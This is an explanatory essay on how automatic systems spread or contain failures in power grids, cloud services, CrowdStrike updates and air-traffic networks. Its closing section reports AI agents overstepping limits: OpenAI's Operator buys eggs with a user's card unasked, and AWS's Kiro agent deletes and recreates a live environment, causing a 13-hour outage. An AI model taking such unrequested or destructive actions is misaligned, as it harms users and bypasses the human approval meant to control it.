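At 4:05:57 pm, a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, a major line. It was carrying so much current at such a low voltage that the relay's readings resembled those of a distant short circuit, though there was none. Power then surged along other routes towards Cleveland, and relays elsewhere disconnected lines for similar reasons. By 4:13 pm, the cascade was over and more than 500 generating units had shut down.

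Relays had spread the outage within minutes, but they also contained it by disconnecting the failing area from the rest of the eastern grid, which kept running. They also saved most of the equipment from serious damage, so operators could restore power in days instead of waiting months for new transformers.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) summarises the official causes as operator error, poor line maintenance and a shortage of reactive power, which supports voltage. The task force wanted a single body to write and enforce reliability rules, which had been voluntary. In 2005, Congress passed a law to make them mandatory, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) now writes and enforces them, subject to government approval.

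One of those rules, PRC-023, addresses the kind of mistake that disconnected Sammis–Star. Under its most commonly cited option, a relay must not disconnect a line until the current exceeds 150% of the maximum the line can carry for about four hours. The relay still reacts instantly to a short circuit, but the rule restricts automatic disconnection during moderate overloads, when people have enough time to reduce the load.

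### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

People had much less time to react in the Iberian blackout, which began with excessive voltage. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first of its kind and the most severe in Europe for over 20 years. ENTSO-E appointed a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel included people from the affected operators and regulators, but experts from Austria and Hungary led it.

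Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which sustains the electric and magnetic fields in equipment but does no useful work by itself. Equipment raises the voltage nearby when it produces reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a transmission line does both. It produces a roughly constant amount, but the amount it absorbs rises with the square of the current, so a lightly loaded line pushes the voltage up. For example, a line that produces 50 units and absorbs 40 at full current absorbs only 10 at half the current, which increases its surplus from 10 units to 40.

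In Spain, most wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units while generating 100 MW would absorb 10 units at 50 MW, and none once it disconnected. If high voltage made a plant disconnect, the voltage rose further.

In the half hour before the blackout, there were two episodes of oscillation, in which power swung back and forth across the grid. Bialek attributes the first to malfunctioning controls at an unnamed solar plant. Operators reduced exports to France and reconnected internal lines, which damped the oscillations but left each line carrying less power. They had also switched off some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the oscillations. Each of these steps made a later rise in voltage more likely.

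Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a detailed timeline from the panel's 472-page final report.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 pm | Voltage starts to rise at many points, while large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing another 727 MW |
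| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The last link was lost 27 seconds after the disconnection near Granada. More than 50 million people lost power. Relays on the French border again contained the failure, and the rest of Europe was hardly affected, apart from a brief disturbance in southern France.

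Spain had shunt reactors that might have helped, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a slide briefing by the panel. People had to decide to connect the rest and switch it on by hand, and they ran out of time. Power Magazine reports that the panel's simulations also indicate that a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

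Some plants disconnected sooner than they should have, because their owners had set the protection too sensitively or measured the voltage in the wrong place. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain let its main grid reach 435 kilovolts at times, compared with 420 in Portugal, but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age.

The automatic defence plan worked as intended but failed because its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation and had not considered a cascade caused by high voltage. When the frequency began to fall, relays disconnected customers to bring demand back in line with supply, which is the right response to an ordinary shortage. But those customers' equipment had been absorbing reactive power, and disconnecting them also reduced the load on the lines. Both effects raised the voltage further, and more generators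 disconnected.

North Macedonia had a blackout on 18 May 2025, three weeks after the Iberian one. According to ENTSO-E (2026), its grid ran above its 420-kilovolt limit, and then all the transformers linking the main grid to the next voltage level down disconnected. Because the two grids showed a similar weakness, it is harder to treat the Iberian blackout as a freak event.

### Restoring power in Spain and Portugal

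Engineers can usually undo a blackout, but slowly. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so engineers begin with the few that don't, then reconnect other plants and customers in small steps, keeping supply and demand balanced. They can also bring in power from neighbouring countries. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid from within failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Portugal's grid was fully back at 12:22 am and Spain's at about 4 am.

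Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, later inspected nine hydroelectric stations and one distribution company. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports that the regulator considered the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had tested the whole process beforehand. Some power stations in the emergency plans were unavailable when Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, needed them. ENTSO-E's panel recommends realistic restart tests every three years.

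### Who was responsible in Spain

Red Eléctrica blames the blackout on power plants that absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. The power companies reply that Red Eléctrica already knew about voltage problems from earlier warnings, according to Nació Digital's *La CNMC obre nous expedients sancionadors a 35 empreses per l'apagada*. The Spanish government's June 2025 report found several causes, including miscalculations by Red Eléctrica's parent company, and ruled out a cyberattack, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by 'overvoltage' and 'chain reaction' says Spain*.

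The evidence supports part of each side's case. ENTSO-E's panel found that several large conventional generators reached the required reactive output less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty for this. But Red Eléctrica decided which plants would run that day, and Bialek counts only ten conventional plants providing continuous voltage control, few of them in the south, where much of the trouble arose. In April 2026, the CNMC opened a case against Red Eléctrica for an alleged "very serious" infringement in how it scheduled that day's generation, according to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026).

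According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), Red Eléctrica also says the panel's conclusions show no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout. This overstates the conclusions, because the panel explicitly declined to assign liability to anyone.

Red Eléctrica accuses the regulator, the CNMC, of taking too long to update a voltage rule from 2000, and the company's president has alleged a conflict of interest, according to Cándido in *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout*. The CNMC approved a new version of the rule about a month after the blackout but maintains that the existing rules were sufficient.

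The stronger explanation for the 2025 blackout is that Spain expanded renewable energy without changing the rules for voltage control, though many people blamed renewable energy itself. Portugal also relies heavily on wind and solar power, but it requires those plants to help control voltage automatically. Bialek notes that Portugal had no voltage problem of its own before Spain's collapse brought down its grid.

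By May 2026, the CNMC had opened 66 cases. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout* that the CNMC has stressed that the cases do not in themselves attribute the blackout to the companies involved. Only three cases alleged very serious infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Such infringements can bring fines of up to €60 million. The first fines the CNMC prepared, in December 2026, were for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026).

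The sums in civil court may be larger. In November 2026, the energy company Repsol sued Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for €120 million over its losses, and it also holds Red Eléctrica responsible (Irigoyen, 2026, *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million*).

Since the blackout, Red Eléctrica has kept more conventional plants running to control voltage and prevent a repeat. It estimated that this had cost €666 million by April 2026, or about four cents a day for a typical household on the regulated tariff. The total is over a thousand times the maximum fine for a minor infringement, so small fines alone would give companies little reason to care about the costs they impose on everyone else.

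### Data centres that disconnect together

Customers can also destabilise a grid by disconnecting all at once. In Virginia on the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment switched the line back on several times, in case the fault had cleared, and each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*, about 60 data centres switched to their own backup power, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand.

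NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warns operators that simultaneous losses of load can follow a fault even when protective equipment clears it normally. After three voltage dips within about a minute, many data centres stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this "3 strikes you're out". The rule sensibly protects a single data centre's computers from an unreliable supply, but when dozens of data centres in one area follow it, a single faulty line can disconnect them all in a common-cause failure.

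Losing demand raises frequency and voltage. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that engineers had always planned for the sudden loss of large power plants but had not expected to lose so much demand at once. The grid coped in 2024, although operators had to lower the voltage and the data centres took hours to return to the grid.

A loss of similar size followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026) describes the larger loss in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation for PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC. A cable came loose from a connector on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let it overheat. About 3,800 MW of demand disconnected, nearly 4% of PJM's total and 22% of the demand in the local utility's area.

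According to the preliminary timeline, data centres using nearly 3,000 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, and about a minute later data centres using roughly another 1,100 MW switched too. The event thus combined a common cause with a short cascade. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and the data centres reconnected within half an hour.

The utility's protective equipment worked as designed, clearing the fault within about a twentieth of a second each time. The data centres may also have disconnected as designed, which would mean that their design is at fault. PJM quoted one of its officials as saying of the data centres, "we feel they are disconnecting too early". A larger loss is possible, because the two main groups of data centres in northern Virginia have recorded maximum loads of about 4,200 and 2,200 MW, although not necessarily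 at the same time.

In September 2025, NERC issued an alert recommending how to connect and study large loads. NERC's *Incident Review* (2026) then examined similar behaviour by cryptocurrency mines. NERC is now drafting mandatory standards, and the federal energy regulator has told it to submit the first by 31 December 2026. These would cover the conditions for connecting data centres and the information engineers need to model them. A minimum standard for staying connected during voltage dips is expected only in 2027.

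The draft rules would require a site's owner to register if the site uses at least 50 MW and connects at 100 kilovolts or more. Seventy-six sites using 50 MW each would together use 3,800 MW. Limiting the size of each site therefore can't prevent a mass disconnection, but requiring all of them to stay connected could.

### Rules that grade automatic schemes

Engineers also build automatic schemes that cover more than a single line. NERC calls such a scheme a remedial action scheme if it detects conditions specified in advance and takes corrective action, such as disconnecting generators or customers. For example, if one of three lines from a large dam fails, a scheme might immediately shut down some of the dam's turbines so that the other two lines don't overload.

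Such a scheme can fail by not acting when it should or by acting when it shouldn't. NERC's standard PRC-012-2 classes a scheme as "limited impact" if neither failure could cause or contribute to a cascade, a voltage collapse or certain other kinds of instability. The owner must submit a new scheme to the regional reliability coordinator, a body that oversees a large part of the grid, and resolve any objections before switching it on.

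A scheme without the limited-impact label must meet two further requirements. If any single component malfunctions and triggers the scheme by mistake, the grid must stay stable and within its limits. If any single component fails when the scheme should act, the grid must still perform as the planning rules require. In practice, the owner often has to install duplicate sensors, communications and controllers.

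Utilities in western North America already classified automatic protection schemes as local, wide-area or safety-net, based on what would happen if a scheme failed to act.

| Class | What puts a scheme in it | What the owner must show |
|---|---|---|
| Limited impact (NERC) | Neither a failure to act nor a mistaken action could contribute to a cascade or instability | That this is true, with a new evaluation at least every five years and a test at least every twelve |
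| Other schemes (NERC) | A failure or mistaken action could have wider effects | That the grid can withstand any single component's failure or malfunction, with an evaluation at least every five years and a test at least every six |
| Local (western) | Failure to act would cost less than 300 MW of demand and 1,000 MW of generation, and would not breach regional performance rules | NERC accepts schemes that passed the earlier regional review as limited impact |
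| Wide-area (western) | Failure to act would exceed at least one of those limits | The stricter NERC requirements, unless reviewers find that the scheme has limited impact |
| Safety net (western) | The scheme is for extreme events, such as the loss of several major lines | That a mistaken action would not destabilise the grid, unless reviewers find limited impact; less about a failure to act, because planning rules set few targets for such events |

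None of these classes requires a person's approval before a scheme acts. As the possible damage grows, the owner has to provide more evidence and more backup equipment.

Automatic protection can leave fewer customers without power than protection that waits for a person's approval, even if half of its actions are mistakes. Suppose a scheme prevents a blackout of a million customers by cutting off 20,000 of them, and that the grid needs it once every ten years, but it also acts by mistake once every ten years. It then cuts off an average of 4,000 customers a year. Requiring a person's approval might eliminate the mistakes, but if the person would be too slow nine times out of ten, an average of about 90,000 customers a year would lose power.

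However, if a mistaken action could black out a million customers, the automatic scheme would cut off about 102,000 customers a year and would be worse than waiting for a person to act. Automation is therefore justified only if mistaken actions are proven to have small effects, which is why NERC's requirements cover mistaken actions as well as failures to act.

The western limits also have a weakness, because a loss below them can still spread widely. The first disconnection in Spain's final cascade removed only 355 MW of generation, well below the 1,000 MW limit for a local scheme. It did so much damage because the voltage was already high and nearby plants were close to disconnecting. An estimate of reach based on the direct loss would have been too low, so engineers have to simulate the grid in bad conditions as well as normal ones.

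A separate NERC standard, CIP-002, rates the computer systems that control the grid by how much damage their loss or misuse could do within 15 minutes. Systems at the main control centres of reliability coordinators are high impact. A system shared by generating units at one site is medium impact if it could affect 1,500 MW or more. A common control system is also medium impact if it can disconnect 300 MW or more of customer load without a human operator starting the process. Most other control systems are low impact.

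Owners of high- and medium-impact systems must meet stricter security requirements, such as tighter control over who can access them. Having backup equipment doesn't lower a system's rating, because the definition excludes redundancy from the assessment. This rule makes sense for cyberattacks because an attacker who can disable one controller can often disable an identical backup.

The shared-system rule also accounts for failures with a common cause. If four 500 MW generating units at one site depend on one controller, that controller can affect 2,000 MW and the rating rises. An owner can reduce the security burden by giving each unit entirely separate controls, so that no single system can affect 1,500 MW. This also limits how far a failure can spread. But the standard assesses each site's generation separately, so its ratings don't account for a fault in software that many sites buy from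 the same supplier.

### Why the widest failures require automation

The power-grid protection with the widest reach is compulsory and automatic. NERC's standard PRC-006 requires regions to plan for relays that disconnect customers, without human approval, when the grid's frequency falls too low. The plans must handle a shortage of up to 25% of demand. In a region with 40 million customers, that could mean cutting power to around ten million of them to keep it on for the rest.

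A rule that reserved such far-reaching decisions for people would defeat the purpose of automatic protection. In Spain, an operator would have had 22 seconds to act between the disconnection near Granada and the point when the grid began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. Operators had an hour in 2003, but they used most of it finding out that they had a problem.

The people who design a load-shedding scheme decide in advance who will lose power and under what conditions, and others review the plan. They have months to consider a choice that an operator would have to make in seconds. The relays disconnect customers in stages, so that a small shortage affects fewer people than a large one. They can therefore cut power to many people without an operator's approval, but only as the plan specifies.

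After the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E's investigation panel recommended more automation. It wants operators to control shunt reactors automatically instead of by hand. It also wants new defence plans that respond to rapid changes in voltage, since the existing plans respond mainly to frequency. Waymo similarly gave its cars more autonomy after the San Francisco outage overwhelmed its remote staff.

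If many automatic reactors responded to the same voltage reading at once, they could pull the voltage too low, disconnect, and let it rise again. Bialek notes that some automatic voltage equipment already has delays to avoid unnecessary switching. Designers would have to balance such delays against the need to respond quickly in an event like the one in Spain, and test how the reactors interact with each other and with nearby power plants.

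People still make many of the decisions that allow them enough time, such as how to manage moderate overloads, which plants to run and how to rebuild the grid after a blackout. Restoration is especially hard to automate because it depends on which equipment has survived and which plants can start, and a wrong step can cause another collapse. It also depends heavily on communications. The panel found that voice systems at some distributors and power plants failed during the Iberian restoration, and it recommends at least 24 hours of backup for them.

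### Machine learning in the control room

Most of the automation described so far follows fixed rules. In the control room, machine learning mainly advises people. Grid operators have used it for years to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants. A bad forecast can lead them to schedule the wrong plants, but people and other software have a chance to correct it during the day.

In July 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator would test Genie, a generative AI program from the software company OATI. Genie would first read and summarise reports about equipment that was out of service, which staff had been searching by hand. It could later make some decisions itself. In April 2025, PJM announced a partnership with Google and its sister project Tapestry to use AI to review requests to connect new power plants. These reviews take months or years, so staff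 have plenty of time to check the results.

Even when software only advises, its failure can have wide effects if every operator in a control room relies on it. FirstEnergy's alarm program could not disconnect a line, yet its failure kept people from preventing the 2003 blackout. A summary that omitted one crucial outage could have a similar effect, particularly if staff had stopped reading the original reports.

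Software acts alone more often at the edges of the grid. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, uses forecasts and optimisation to decide when batteries buy and sell electricity, and submits the bids automatically. One battery's mistake would normally be small and mostly cost its owner money. But if many batteries used the same software and it made the same error about a price, they could all charge or discharge together, much like trading programs that share a model.

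NERC's existing rules leave little room for machine learning to take over a control room, because they require certified human operators in the positions responsible for running the high-voltage grid in real time. A learning system could instead become part of a remedial action scheme, but NERC defines these schemes as responding to conditions specified in advance. Most changes to a scheme's logic also require a new review before the scheme can return to service, and the reliability coordinator has four months to complete it. Retraining a model would probably count as such a change, so a model that kept learning from live data could hardly comply.

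An owner could freeze the model after training and submit that version. Reviewers would have to establish what it does in rare conditions, for which there may be little training data. Engineers can trace every branch of a scheme that shuts down two turbines when one line fails, but they can only sample the behaviour of a large neural network. A compromise might be to let the model choose only among a few actions that engineers have already shown to be safe in any order, which would limit the damage if it chose badly.

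## Cloud automation and software updates: AWS in 2025 and CrowdStrike in 2024

Reviewers can take months to approve a change to an automatic protection scheme on the North American grid, but cloud and security companies change their live systems all the time, and software makes many of those changes without anyone's approval. In October 2025, programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, deleted the address of an AWS database and disrupted services for more than 14 hours. In July 2024, a single faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers.

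### How AWS lost an address

AWS groups its data centres into regions. The 2025 fault began in the Northern Virginia region, which InfoQ (2025) calls the most popular. Programs find DynamoDB, an AWS database service, by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the addresses of machines that can answer. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which need frequent updates as AWS adds machines or machines fail, so AWS automated the updates.

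AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs. The DNS Planner draws up plans for which machines should receive traffic, and the DNS Enactor puts the latest plan into effect. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate locations, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Late on 19 October, two of them interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
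2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the newest.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced the newest plan with its own old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor finished its round and deleted all plans much older than its own, including the one that had just gone live.

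This removed every machine's address from the record at once. It also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which two processes finish. AWS ran several Enactors to make the system more reliable, yet this race could not have happened with only one. The piece of zirconium that blocked the coolant at the Fermi reactor was also a safety measure. The AWS programs followed fixed rules, unlike the AI coding agent that press reports have linked to another AWS outage.

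### Fourteen hours of knock-on failures

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's address disappears and new connections fail |
| 12:38 am | Engineers trace the problem to the DNS records |
| 1:15 am | Temporary fixes restore some internal tools that engineers need for the repair |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the records, and customers can reconnect by 2:40 |
| 4:14 am | Engineers start restarting the overloaded system that manages EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers |
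| 5:28 am | New virtual servers start to launch again, but many lack network connections |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off a safeguard that is removing healthy equipment from service |
| 1:50 pm | EC2 recovers fully |
| 2:20 pm | The last of the main services recovers |

About 80% of the outage came after customers could reach DynamoDB again. Virtual servers that were already running kept working throughout, but EC2 could not launch new ones. EC2's management system holds a "lease" on each physical machine, a claim that expires unless the system renews it using DynamoDB. The leases gradually ran out while the database was unreachable. Once it was back, the system tried to renew them all, but this took so long that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

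Suppose such a system can process 100 attempts a minute, and each attempt expires after ten minutes. If 500 are waiting, all succeed within five minutes. If 5,000 are waiting, the first 1,000 succeed and the other 4,000 expire, and a new attempt for each joins the back of the queue. If the system still works through the expired attempts first, it will reach each new attempt too late and never renew another lease. A backlog like Waymo's shrinks once new requests slow down, whereas this kind can last until someone clears the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

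The safeguard that engineers switched off at 9:36 am was part of AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers and remove any that fail a health check. New servers had gone into service before their network settings arrived, so healthy equipment sometimes failed the checks. The load balancers kept removing equipment and putting it back, which overloaded the checking system. The resulting delays triggered the safeguard, which moved traffic away from whole groups of data centres. As in Spain's blackout, automatic protection had made a shortage worse. Once engineers disabled the safeguard, the healthy equipment returned to service and the connection errors stopped.

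Regions are supposed to contain such failures, and they largely did. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. But some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, lost access in every region for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift check users' permissions through Northern Virginia. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*.

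AWS's support centre switched to another region as designed, but many customers still couldn't report the problem because an account-checking system returned wrong responses, which locked out legitimate users. The support centre could bypass that system only if it returned no response.

### Switching the automation off

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactor worldwide, although they had failed in only one region. It said it would fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on. It didn't explain why it disabled them everywhere, but other regions presumably ran the same software and could have failed the same way. Companies rarely disable an automatic system everywhere after one local failure. Knight Capital, for example, corrected only the system that had failed in 2011, and a different one nearly destroyed the company the next year.

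Turning off this automation probably made updates slower or more laborious, since AWS describes it as crucial for adding capacity and handling hardware failures. Doing without it for a while still seems reasonable to avoid another outage of this size, even if the race condition was unlikely to recur soon.

Rather than have a person approve each DNS plan, AWS plans to restrict what the software can do. For instance, each load balancer will have a limit on how much capacity it can remove when health checks fail, much as European rules limit how many times a trading strategy can execute. If the limit were 20% and a faulty check marked every server as unhealthy, 80% would stay in service. But if 30% of the servers really were broken, a third of those would keep receiving traffic.

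### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches customers' computers for attacks. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early so that malware can't start first. An error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole machine.

Before the crash, CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, first on its own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent detection rules, which it calls Rapid Response Content, to customers' machines without staging, so that it could respond quickly to new threats. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) emphasises that these rules are configuration data and not code. The company chose its precautions by the type of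 update, even though a bad rule could crash as many machines as bad code.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a type of rule introduced in February 2024. The rule type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. All the tests and early rules had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the software never read the missing input. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value there. An automatic validator approved the rule because it was also designed for 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the software then read past the end of its list of inputs, and Windows crashed.

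CrowdStrike had already released four rules of this type without trouble, and it cites that record as one reason it trusted the new ones. But none of the four used the 21st input, so their success was no evidence that using it was safe.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of almost 110,000 a minute. These were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but hospitals and airlines depended on some of them, so the percentage is a poor measure of the harm.

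Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet downloaded it but didn't repair those that had crashed. Many kept restarting and crashing before they could receive the corrected version, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. At ten minutes each, a million such repairs would take about 167,000 hours. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of its Windows installations online had returned to over 97% of the pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Those percentages include computers that never crashed, so the recovery rate among those that did must have been lower.

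### Staged release

In a staged release, a company sends a change to a small group of machines and checks the results before sending it to a larger group. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 0.1% of the 8.5 million machines, about 8,500 would have crashed. Even if staff had again taken 78 minutes to react, no more machines would have crashed, as long as the next stage couldn't begin without good results from the first.

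CrowdStrike now releases new detection rules in stages, first to a small "canary" group and then to successively wider rings of customers, with a waiting period at each stage to collect data on crashes and other problems. This should limit the damage from a mistake that nobody has anticipated. Customers can also choose when and where they receive the rules. Other changes prevent the same crash from recurring. The software now checks that an input exists before reading it, and the company tests each input with specific values as well as wildcards and tests every new rule before release. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the code.

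Staged releases can miss rare faults. If a fault crashes one machine in 10,000, there is about a 43% chance that none of the first 8,500 will crash. That isn't too serious, because the full release would crash only about 850 machines. Faults that stay dormant and later affect every machine are more dangerous. The software with the missing input went through a staged release in February and passed every stage because no rule used that input yet.

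Releasing security updates in stages can also give attackers more time to reach unprotected customers. If a release has four stages with an hour's wait between them, the last customers receive protection three hours after the first. A company could let urgent rules skip the stages, but CrowdStrike's old procedure was already an exception made for speed.

### Partition into cells

Staged release limits how many machines a bad change reaches at first. Partitioning, which divides a service into separate cells, limits the damage from failures in a running system. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* gives the example of a service that runs on eight servers. If every server can handle every customer's requests, a malformed request that crashes one server may go to the next and crash it too, until all eight are down.

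AWS could divide the eight servers into four fixed pairs and assign each customer to one pair. The bad request would crash at most two servers, and only a quarter of customers would lose service. Shuffle sharding reduces that share with the same servers by letting the pairs overlap. Eight servers can form 28 different pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2), and AWS spreads customers across all of them. If one customer's requests crash both servers in its pair, only customers assigned to the same pair lose both servers.

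| Arrangement | Customers who lose all their servers | Customers who lose one of two |
|---|---|---|
| Every server handles everyone | 100% | None |
| Four fixed pairs | 25% | None |
| 28 overlapping pairs | 3.6% (1 in 28) | 43% (12 in 28) |

The 43% keep their service only if their software tries the second server when the first doesn't respond. The surviving servers also need spare capacity. If customers are spread evenly across the pairs and divide their requests equally between their two servers, the load on each of the six surviving servers rises by about 29%. Without enough capacity for that increase, they could fail one after another. Fixed pairs avoid this risk because the other six servers carry no extra load.

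Shuffle sharding also helps mainly when one customer causes the trouble. If two of the eight servers fail at random, there is a one in seven chance that they belong to the same fixed pair, in which case a quarter of customers lose service; otherwise nobody does. On average, 3.6% of customers lose service, the same as with overlapping pairs, although overlapping pairs avoid the larger outage.

The numbers improve quickly with more servers. Route 53, AWS's DNS service, assigns each customer's domain to four of 2,048 virtual servers. This allows about 730 billion combinations, so AWS can give every domain its own combination and ensure that no two domains share more than two servers. If attackers flood one domain with traffic, the others should be barely affected.

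However, customers in separate cells can still fail together if the cells share a dependency. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that a complicated system for assigning customers to cells can become a weak point, and that cells that rely on each other lose some of the benefit of separation. Redshift's dependence on Northern Virginia was this kind of mistake.

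### Faults that reach every cell

Dividing a system into cells can't stop a fault that reaches every cell at once. The Enactors published DynamoDB's empty record through Route 53, and nothing in AWS's account of the outage suggests that Route 53 itself failed. Its servers could be isolated from each other and still all give out the same empty record. CrowdStrike's customers were even more separate, as different organisations with their own computers and networks, but they all took rules from the same supplier.

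A company can reduce this risk by changing one cell at a time, and AWS has published advice on organising software deployments to match how its systems fail. In the example with eight servers, AWS could update one server first. A quarter of customers would use that server, but each of them would also have another still running the old version. This takes discipline, because changes to configuration files, DNS records and lists of permissions can also reach every cell, so they need to be staged too. CrowdStrike staged its software releases but not its detection rules.

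### The US air-traffic ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, a flood of automatic messages spread through the network that connects US air traffic control sites. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary findings that Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave Congress on 1 December. A technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, and didn't know that the fibre line he was connecting had a fault. When he forced the configuration through, it set off the flood on a backup copper line.

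The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, according to FAA figures in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. These attempts destabilised old equipment and disrupted radio and radar feeds at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. The government halted departures across the country, and traffic resumed at 8:15 pm Eastern time, nearly five hours after the trouble began. Operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

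The companies involved disagree about the cause. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent switch from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise says that a device it supplied, which L3Harris installed, worked exactly as configured (Burke, 2026, *‘Incompatibility Between Two Different Network Routers’ Caused FAA Air Ground-Stop Network Shutdown*). But the FAA and L3Harris both describe a local problem that became national because equipment automatically flooded the network with messages.

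Stopping everything worked better here than it did for the robotaxis. Holding a plane at the gate delays its passengers but doesn't endanger them, even when thousands of planes are held at once. Aircraft already in the air still needed controllers, who still had some radio and radar feeds.

To end the flood, L3Harris cut off the El Dorado site and another in Amarillo, Texas. The FAA switched off a broadcasting function on the routers where the trouble had started and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. AWS also disabled an automatic function in places where it had not yet failed.

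## AI agents with access to live systems

The programs behind the AWS outage and the air-traffic ground stop could make only the kinds of changes their developers had written into them. An AI agent works out its own steps towards a goal, so it may attempt anything its access permits. That access comes from credentials, such as passwords and tokens (strings of characters that identify a program to another system), and from connections to email, payment cards, databases and the web.

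What an agent can damage depends more on its credentials and connections than on its task. Suppose a company asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake on its website. If the agent's credential can edit only that page, the worst likely result is a ruined page. If the agent uses an administrator's login that can also delete the customer database, the database is at risk too. A conventional spell-checking script would be fairly safe even with that login, because it contains no command to delete anything.

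*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 reported failures, describes a mild case. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. He had asked only for information, but the agent was connected to a grocery service and able to pay.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse. The paper calls for stricter safeguards for riskier uses, and ranks an agent that schedules meetings as less risky than one that deploys code. That ranking makes sense only if each agent's access matches its job. A scheduling agent with full access to a manager's email can also email every customer in the address book.

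### The Kiro outage at AWS

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also found that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave the tools the same permissions. Such a change normally requires a second person's approval, but these engineers could proceed without it.

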